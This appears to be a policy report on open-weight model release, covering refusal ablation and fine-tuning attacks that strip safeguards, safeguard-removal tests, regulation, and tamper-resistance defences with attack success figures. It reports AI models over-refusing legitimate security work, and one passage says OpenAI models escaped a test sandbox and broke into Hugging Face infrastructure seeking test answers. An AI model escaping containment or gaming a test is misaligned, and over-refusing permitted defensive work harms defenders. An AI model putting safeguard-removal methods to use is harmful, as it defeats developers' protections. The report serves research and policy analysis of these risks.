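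The answer also depends on the comparison. Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning, both of which require the attacker to have the weights. The difference may be much larger between an open model and a closed one, because a customer of a closed service cannot edit the weights. Publishing the weights could therefore add a lot of risk even if ablation adds little to the risk of an open model.

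This is why people can accept the argument about ablation and still disagree about release. Lermen and colleagues also held that refusal training does not prevent misuse once the weights are public, but concluded that developers should test what fine-tuning can do to a model before deciding whether to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework cannot settle release decisions because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits.

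### What open weights offer

Those who favour publication generally think the benefits are large. The most practical benefit is local control, which matters especially to hospitals and banks with confidential records. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI compared two models on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve reliably, and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices.

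Researchers also benefit from open weights, which let them study a model's internals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents others from repeating experiments on them. Safeguards can also obstruct research. One group needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

Open weights also have a political benefit, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for all its users, whereas people who have a model's weights can set different limits. Kapoor and colleagues think this matters because models increasingly affect how people find information and communicate. But people who can set different limits can also remove refusal altogether, so it would be hard to keep all of this benefit while preventing abliteration.

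Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) similarly argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban.

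More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 2026. They include OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, but not Anthropic. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software built on AI models, and would presumably gain if good models were cheap and widely available. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the letter's arguments, though they may still be right.

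The benefits also have limits. Without the training data, researchers often cannot trace the source of a model's biases. Open weights may increase competition among companies that build on models, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they will do much to reduce concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power.

### Refusals that block security work

Some security specialists argue that safeguards hold back defenders more than attackers. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company used language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked these requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the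 attacker's data and the affected credentials in-house.

In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacker was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped a restricted test environment and were looking for answers to the test.

The incident is good evidence that defenders can need a model they control. It is weaker evidence that they need one without refusal training, because Hugging Face did not mention modifying GLM-5.2 in its disclosure. It also does not show that attackers already rely on open weights, since these attackers were a developer's own models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

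Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the problem more systematically. They collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the one open-weight model, refused 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most important work, at 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software.

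The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, but only 13.7% when the researchers reworded those requests to leave it out. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious.

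These rates probably overstate outright refusal. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, and they also counted replies that gave only generic advice. The models date from 2024, but the Hugging Face incident suggests the problem remained two years later.

Campbell and colleagues emphasise that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can fine-tune away refusals, while a defender bound by an organisation's rules will usually have to use a model with its safeguards in place. This imbalance could justify publishing more weights, but it could equally justify better refusal training or less restricted access for verified security teams. Campbell and colleagues call for models that better recognise a user's intent.

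Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that restricting access mainly hurts defenders because attackers already have powerful open models and can make them more useful by removing their safety training. He wants closed models with strong cybersecurity abilities to be widely available under monitoring, and American developers to release more open weights. He also argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it.

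### Who can clear a lower bar

The cost comparison leaves out some obstacles an attacker faces. Lermen and colleagues withheld their training examples and exact methods to make their work harder to copy. Ablation doesn't require examples of harmful answers, so withholding them doesn't prevent it. Someone who could easily afford fine-tuning, but lacked the examples or the skill to produce them, might be able to remove refusal with ablation. Even a small reduction in difficulty could matter if many people were almost able to remove refusal already.

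The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face suggest that the technique appealed to many people. They do not show how many of those people would otherwise have used fine-tuning, or how many wanted a model for harmful purposes.

A defender of the original argument can reply that one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result. Volkov's changes to Llama 3 would fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people could add to their own copies. He also noted that within 20 days someone had publicly released a version of Llama 3 70B with its refusal training undone. People who download a model like this do not need the skill to make it themselves. Some did not need a modified model, because many developers at the time published models with no safety training.

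This reply is strongest for popular models that somebody has already modified. An easier method could still matter in the first days after a release, or for less popular models that few skilled people bother to modify.

The argument that closing one route achieves little depends on how many other routes remain open, so it would also be weaker if developers made every cheap method fail. In the *Breaking Bad* audit, gpt-oss-120b resisted two kinds of steering, but that alone gave little protection, because the audit did not test whether fine-tuning would work. If fine-tuning had become expensive as well, blocking ablation would give much more protection.

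### Whether a judgement from 2024 still holds

Arditi and colleagues made their judgement about models they considered to have relatively low potential for misuse. They warned that rapid progress could soon make the risk significant, especially if models began to act more autonomously in the world. Lermen and colleagues had given a similar warning the year before.

A method can lower the bar by the same amount and still add more risk as models improve. Roughly:

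added risk = extra people who misuse the model × harm each can do with its help

Suppose ablation allows 100 more people to misuse a model. If the model helps them no more than a web search would, the added risk is close to zero. But if it can carry out much of a cyberattack, the same 100 people could do serious damage. So the added risk may be more than marginal even if ablation only "marginally lowers the bar" in terms of the effort required.

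Open models have improved considerably since 2024. AISI estimated in 2026 that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack.

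According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released the previous month, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate.

AISI's tests also provide some support for the original argument. Refusals hardly hindered the testers, even though the open models still had their safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. If a model rarely refuses to help with cyberattacks, ablation cannot add much to the risk. This may not hold for other subjects, such as biological weapons, where refusal training may be stricter.

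The low estimate that Kapoor and colleagues gave for software flaws now looks less reliable. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the most advanced tools, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Saxe still expects defenders to benefit more, noting that AI has for several years been able to help trick people into giving up access without revolutionising attackers' operations. But tricking people is a different ability from finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and AISI thinks defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities may be available without the same safeguards.

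## The view that removable safeguards should limit which weights are published

Some people who accept that refusal training offers little protection once the weights are public think this should limit which weights are published. They argue that a developer should judge a model by what it could do for someone who has removed its refusals, because somebody probably will remove them.

Proponents of this view want developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model could help people cause serious harm, they think the developer should limit the release or keep the weights private. A developer could still publish a model that loses its refusals easily, provided the model has few dangerous capabilities.

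Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to decide before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

Developers have often measured something else. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, notes that Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of Gemma and Llama 3 by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Those figures describe the published version, whereas an attacker may use a modified one. The difference can reverse a comparison, as with these two imaginary models:

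| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 99% | 60% |
| Useful answers when the model does not refuse | 80% | 10% |
| Useful answers to all dangerous requests, as published | 0.8% | 4% |
| Useful answers to all dangerous requests, refusal removed | 80% | 10% |

As published, Model A gives a fifth as many dangerous answers as Model B, but it gives eight times as many as Model B after someone removes the refusals from both.

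### What a removal test can establish

A removal test is more informative when the removal succeeds, because if the developer's staff can easily remove the refusals, other people can too. When the staff fail, another method may still work, as happened in the *Breaking Bad* audit.

A developer therefore has little reason to rely on a failed attempt to remove refusal. It is safer to assume that someone will remove it and to measure what the model can do without it. This requires only one copy that does not refuse, which the developer can make by whichever method is easiest.

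Publishing the result in enough detail for others to check may also help attackers. OpenAI described its methods for gpt-oss only in outline and did not release the modified models. It judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a removal test for gpt-oss in August 2025 and said the results contributed to its decision to release the model. Some critics' claim that no major open-weight release has come with a published removal test is therefore too strong.

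The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI applied its own training methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

Further training brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared them with other models.

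Removing refusals made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

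Removing refusals made no difference in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Extra training raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. None of the models tested completed any simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which training on hacking tasks did little to correct.

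OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

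According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area.

OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, and its study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools. But OpenAI did not train the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

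### How this differs from an ablation test

OpenAI removed refusals by further training and did not test ablation. If the critics mean that no major developer has published a test of resistance to ablation, gpt-oss is not a counterexample. The two kinds of test answer different questions:

| | OpenAI's gpt-oss study | A test of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model | Removes refusals and tries to add dangerous skills | Removes refusals |
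| Attacker's computing costs | At least $1 million | A few dollars, on Arditi and colleagues' figures |
| Main question | How dangerous could the model become? | How easily can someone remove its refusals? |

OpenAI's question matters more for a decision about release, because if a well-funded team tries hard and cannot make a model dangerous, someone with a few dollars is unlikely to succeed. An ablation test is a better measure of how many people could remove the refusals, which matters once the model has dangerous abilities that someone might want to use.

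An ablation test can also mislead a developer who runs no other test. Steering failed to remove gpt-oss-120b's refusals in that audit, but OpenAI had already almost eliminated them by training the model a little further.

### Small steps towards a dangerous model

OpenAI could do little to reduce harm after publishing gpt-oss, so it gave more weight to what gpt-oss would add to existing models than it had in its earlier releases. But it warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, which is how dangerous a model is regardless of what else people can download.

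The marginal-risk argument for publication has a weakness when people apply it to one release at a time, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 100 points on some scale and the best open-weight model has 70. If each new release scores three points more than the last, the tenth reaches 100, though no single release adds much risk. Each developer could truthfully have said that its model was only slightly better than one already available.

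The reassuring result for gpt-oss also dates from 2025. According to the study, even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace. The comparison with o3 was reassuring because o3 was below that level. Showing that a new open model is weaker than the best closed model of 2026 would be much less reassuring, because the closed model may itself be dangerous without its safeguards.

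### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the model's documentation, its cyber abilities developed faster than expected, especially for the later stages of an attack.

Z.AI said it would spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, however, lists the model as available through Z.AI's paid subscriptions and programming interface before the weights were published. Either way, the model was still running on machines that Z.AI controlled. Z.AI published the weights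 on August 28.

A delay like this can give defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Z.AI claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These efforts protect people only after maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it, which can easily take longer than two weeks.

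The delay does less to make the safeguards effective, because stronger refusal training helps only with people who use Z.AI's service or run the published model unchanged. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. Two weeks of safety evaluation could still have informed the decision to publish if the evaluators also tested copies with the refusals removed and Z.AI was prepared to cancel the release. Z.AI had set the length of the delay in advance, so it is hard to tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

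A two-week delay is also short. AISI estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, so the delay would extend that gap by roughly a tenth. Developers of closed models can restrict access for much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models to exploit security flaws, and neither company has to set a date when the restriction ends.

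The licence for GLM-5.3 added one lasting condition, which requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Everyone else may run, modify and sell it without a review. The condition might affect large cloud companies, but it doesn't stop a person from removing the refusals at home.

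Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after the launch that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and tests of another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, suggested that such models were still much weaker than the best closed ones at the most serious kind of attack. Whether Z.AI waited long enough depends largely on how much GLM-5.3 helps attackers.

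### What US rules cover

The main US measure is the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told government agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing a model.

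The order does not mention open weights or the removal of safeguards. Its wording does not limit the review to closed models, and a test of ability could in principle show what a model can do without its refusals. But the threshold concerns only cybersecurity, so the ability to help with biological weapons would not make a model count as covered.

The government then narrowed the review. The framework that officials showed companies in August covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It therefore leaves out the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About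 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed its coverage of models as an unanswered question. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers may find it less voluntary in practice than it is on paper.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. This is persuasive for checks after release, when a developer can change a closed model but not copies of an open one. It is less persuasive for the executive order's review, which takes place before release, while the developer of an open-weight model still controls the weights and can change its decision in response to a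 warning.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law that settles the matter. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

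*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
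- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

A power to block models would help with removable safeguards only if the regulator used it before the developer published the weights. MONITOR's approval requirement applies before then. Its effect would also depend on which version of the model the regulator tested. A regulator that tested only the published version would rate Model A in the earlier example as safer than Model B, although Model A is far more dangerous once refusals are removed.

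Other members of Congress want to encourage open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Congress could both support most open releases and require review of only the most capable models.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. It lists initially keeping the weights private as one possible safeguard.

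A developer following the code would therefore find it hard to rely only on refusal training that users could easily remove. But the code lets developers set many of their own limits on acceptable risk, so two developers could reach different decisions about similar models.

### Developers that the rules do not reach

If a government restricts its own developers, foreign ones may still publish equally capable models. The US framework relies on companies that want the government's goodwill, and someone familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that Chinese labs are already the global default for open weights, and proposes a safe harbour, or conditional legal protection, for open weights in the US. On this view, restricting American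 releases would mostly push users towards Chinese models.

The marginal-risk argument is that withholding a model adds little safety if a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous one. But if the model would clearly be the most dangerous one available, withholding it gives defenders time until another developer catches up. That may take only a few months, but the time could be useful if defenders have access to the closed model.

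Governments also have some influence over foreign models. EU rules apply to developers outside the EU that offer models on the European market. In 2025, the US government considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered trade restrictions and an official warning against using the models. Such measures could discourage businesses from using a model, but they would hardly affect an attacker with a private copy.

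Z.AI's conduct suggests that developers may also respond to concerns that no American rule requires them to address. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and helped produce Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open weights. But such a short delay doesn't show that it would withhold a dangerous model altogether, especially if competitors were about to publish theirs.

### Who would control the strongest models

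Keeping the most capable models private would add to the concentration of power that supporters of open weights fear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the Trump administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than competition from Chinese models. That fear would help explain why the administration exempted open weights.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Nvidia and almost all of the US technology industry opposed such restrictions. Anthropic and Nvidia both have a commercial stake in the outcome.

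If open-weight and closed models had to pass the same test, open-weight models would fail more often in practice. The developer of a closed model can argue that filters, monitoring and account bans will contain a dangerous ability. The developer of an open-weight model cannot argue this if users can remove the safeguards. Supporters of restriction can reply that the gap reflects a real difference in risk, and that a limit on the most dangerous models would not affect most open releases.

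That second point may weaken over time. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, more of them will cross it each year, including models that small companies and universities could otherwise have used. Developers could give vetted researchers and security teams access to restricted models, but someone would still have to decide who qualifies, and people who worry about concentrated power object to that kind of control.

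### Where to draw the line

A rule for "dangerous" models has to define the term, which governments have struggled to do. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the US framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a "national-security risk", but that officials have not clearly defined either term, so smaller developers cannot easily tell whether their models qualify.

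A single score would not be enough. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but trailed them at exploiting those flaws, so it could be restricted under a threshold for one ability but not under a threshold for the other. OpenAI also found that some of its results for gpt-oss were uncertain by several percentage points, so random variation could determine whether a model near a threshold is restricted.

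Rules can also fall behind the technology. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that a regulatory system would be out of date within 48 hours of completing any process. This objection is stronger against writing a particular score into law than against requiring a test. A law could require developers to remove refusals from a copy of the model and measure what that copy can do, while letting specialists update the measurements as models change.

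Developers also have to make this judgement. OpenAI decided that the modified gpt-oss was safe enough to publish, and Z.AI decided that two weeks of extra evaluation was enough for GLM-5.3. If developers had to publish evaluation results for models with refusals removed, outsiders could challenge those decisions even before governments agreed on a threshold. But a developer could still publish alarming results and release the weights the same day, unless a regulator could stop it.

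## The view that safeguards can be built to survive editing

If a model's safeguards survived edits to its weights, developers could publish capable models at much lower risk. Researchers have tried three main approaches. One is to train the model against simulated attacks, so that real attacks do less damage. Another is to change how the model represents refusal, so that an attacker cannot easily isolate it. The third is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide little dangerous information even if it never refuses.

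A defence can leave safeguards removable as long as it raises the cost of removing them towards the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, because anyone who can afford that training does not need to tamper with a published model. But attackers can choose the cheapest method, so the defence has to raise the cost of every method they might use.

A safeguard that resists tampering also has to leave the model useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with noise would give very strong protection against tampering, but the resulting model would be useless.

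### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the cycle many times. A second part of the training discourages changes in how the model handles ordinary text:

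training penalty = *a* × (harm after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

A larger *a* puts more weight on resistance, and a larger *b* puts more weight on usefulness.

The researchers used TAR to suppress specialist knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They measured this with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge that tends to go with dangerous information, rather than the dangerous information itself. The researchers then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the protected model.

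| Subject | Unprotected | Protected | Protected, average after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological security | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR protected the model much better than the four other methods in the comparison. Against those methods, the attacks brought the biology score back up to 61–66%. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average, a loss few developers would accept in a competitive market.

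TAR helped much less with refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the protected model and 72.5% against the ordinary version. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) warned against relying too heavily on methods like this in their current state. It used several case studies to show that such defences are very hard to evaluate and that a test can easily make them look more durable than they are.

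### Simpler attacks on the same defences

TAR prepares a model for an attacker who trains it further. But a large model has already learned a lot that could help someone do harm, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether an attacker could do this without fine-tuning.

They examined TAR and a "self-destructing" defence called SEAM. SEAM trains the model so that changes that improve its harmful answers make its ordinary answers worse. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm should therefore end up with a model that is bad at everything. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests, before and after ablation:

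| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues report that, before any attack, the protected models answered fewer than 10% of requests in all but one case. Simple attacks raised the rate to between 16% and 96% across all the models they tested. SEAM offered little protection against ablation. TAR offered more, especially on BeaverTails, but ablation still worked on most AdvBench requests.

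These figures assume a persistent attacker, since the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it. A single copy often answered far fewer requests. On HarmBench, when the model had SEAM, the best single copy chosen in advance answered only 8% of requests, but five copies together were enough to answer 90%.

The amount of protection TAR gives is less clear. Kuo and colleagues report that ablation had a 33% success rate against it on HarmBench in their main comparison, but 77% in another table describing the same search. In a later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests despite TAR, up from 26% in the main comparison. TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM reduced it to 63.0%.

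Kuo and colleagues then built a defence of their own, which simulates ablation during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. They tested it alone and together with TAR:

| Protection for Llama 3.1 8B | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Simulated ablation | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| Both | 43.0% | 67.0% |

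Simulating ablation helped against ablation but not against fine-tuning. Combining the two defences gave some protection against both attacks, but an attacker who chose ablation could still get answers to two-thirds of the requests. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to remove the harmful knowledge, because an attacker can always look for another way past a refusal.

### Making refusal harder to isolate

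*INSEP*, a 2026 paper by researchers at J.P. Morgan Chase, proposes a different defence against ablation, which tries to remove the signal that attackers use to find what to ablate. Ablation relies on harmful and harmless prompts giving different readings along the refusal direction. If the readings overlap, an attacker who looks for the direction finds little of use, and removing it should leave refusal in place.

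The defence measures how far apart the two groups are:

separation = (difference between the average readings)² / (sum of the variances of the readings)

Suppose harmful prompts have an average reading of 7, harmless prompts average 2, and the variance within each group is 1. The separation is 5² / 2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4.6 and 4.4, the separation falls to 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Dividing by the variance prevents training from reducing the separation just by shrinking all the activations.

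Reducing the separation alone might also destroy refusal, so the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse the harmful prompts it used to refuse and to answer the harmless ones it used to answer. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the direction attackers usually look for.

This seems to have happened in Llama 3.2 1B. Before the training, a harmful prompt scored higher along the refusal direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time, but ablating it did not remove refusal either, perhaps because it reflected what the prompts were about rather than the decision to refuse.

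The researchers tested eight models from six families against five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights, including standard ablation, and the fifth supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model complied with forbidden requests. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, then for the protected one:

| Model | Harm after standard ablation | Harm under the strongest attack | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score |
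|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.45 → 0.08 | 0.83 → 0.15 | 6.0% → 8.7% | 46.7% → 48.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.32 → 0.10 | 0.81 → 0.16 | 4.3% → 11.1% | 39.6% → 41.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.85 → 0.13 | 7.9% → 9.6% | 58.2% → 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 → 0.32 | 0.89 → 0.37 | 5.5% → 6.0% | 64.2% → 60.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.17 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 78.2% → 78.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.56 → 0.10 | 4.6% → 9.4% | 66.5% → 62.8% |
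| Phi-4 14B | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.05 | 10.3% → 21.7% | 81.0% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.65 → 0.03 | 0.93 → 0.06 | 5.3% → 10.9% | 79.8% → 76.2% |

Average harm across all the models and attacks fell from 0.499 to 0.083. The protection was weakest for Mistral 7B. The main side effect was more refusals of harmless prompts, which roughly doubled in four models and exceeded a fifth of such prompts in Phi-4. Four of the larger models also lost 3–4 points of general knowledge, a much smaller loss than TAR caused.

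Standard ablation barely worked on the original Gemma and Phi-4 models, but the strongest attack raised harm to about 0.85 in both. A developer who tested only standard ablation might have wrongly decided that the models needed no extra protection.

*INSEP* also retested six earlier defences, and on six of the eight models at least one of them had a lower harm score than the new method. In each case it had damaged the model. One defence brought Gemma 2 2B down to a harm score of 0.007 under standard ablation, for example, but only 17% of that model's replies addressed the question. To account for this, the researchers combined harm with usefulness:

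overall score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of three quality scores) × (share of general knowledge kept)

The quality scores are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. For Phi-4 with the new defence, the product is 0.983 × 0.783 × 0.953 = 0.73, and most of the lost points come from refusing harmless prompts. Over the eight models, the new defence averaged 0.80, the best earlier one 0.56, and the original models 0.47. Each of the six earlier defences left at least one model with a lower score than it had with no defence.

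The new defence does not protect against fine-tuning. After a short fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.2 1B, the protected model had a harm score of 0.717 and the original 0.727. None of the other defences did much better. Fine-tuning is already so cheap that blocking ablation alone would add little to most attackers' costs.

Searching for the refusal direction in more places also weakened the defence against ablation. The highest harm score for the protected Llama 3.2 1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the original model. An extended version of the defence reduced this to 0.13 but needed more than three times as many rounds of training. The researchers did not test a new search designed specifically for the protected model.

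### Building safety in from the start

Developers usually teach refusal after a model has learned most of what it knows, which may be one reason refusal is easy to separate from everything else. Safety pretraining introduces safety earlier, through the text from which the model first learns. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tests which parts of this approach survive ablation.

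The researchers compared 10 models, each in its original and ablated form, for a total of 20 systems. Six were versions of SmolLM2 (a small model with 1.7 billion weights) that differed in their training data. The other four were widely used open models, including the standard SmolLM2. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether the system refused each one.

| Training data for SmolLM2 | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
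|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell a lot, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus labels marking harmful content | Changed little |
| The same rewritten text, plus example refusals | Fell less than without the examples |
| All of these together | Changed least |

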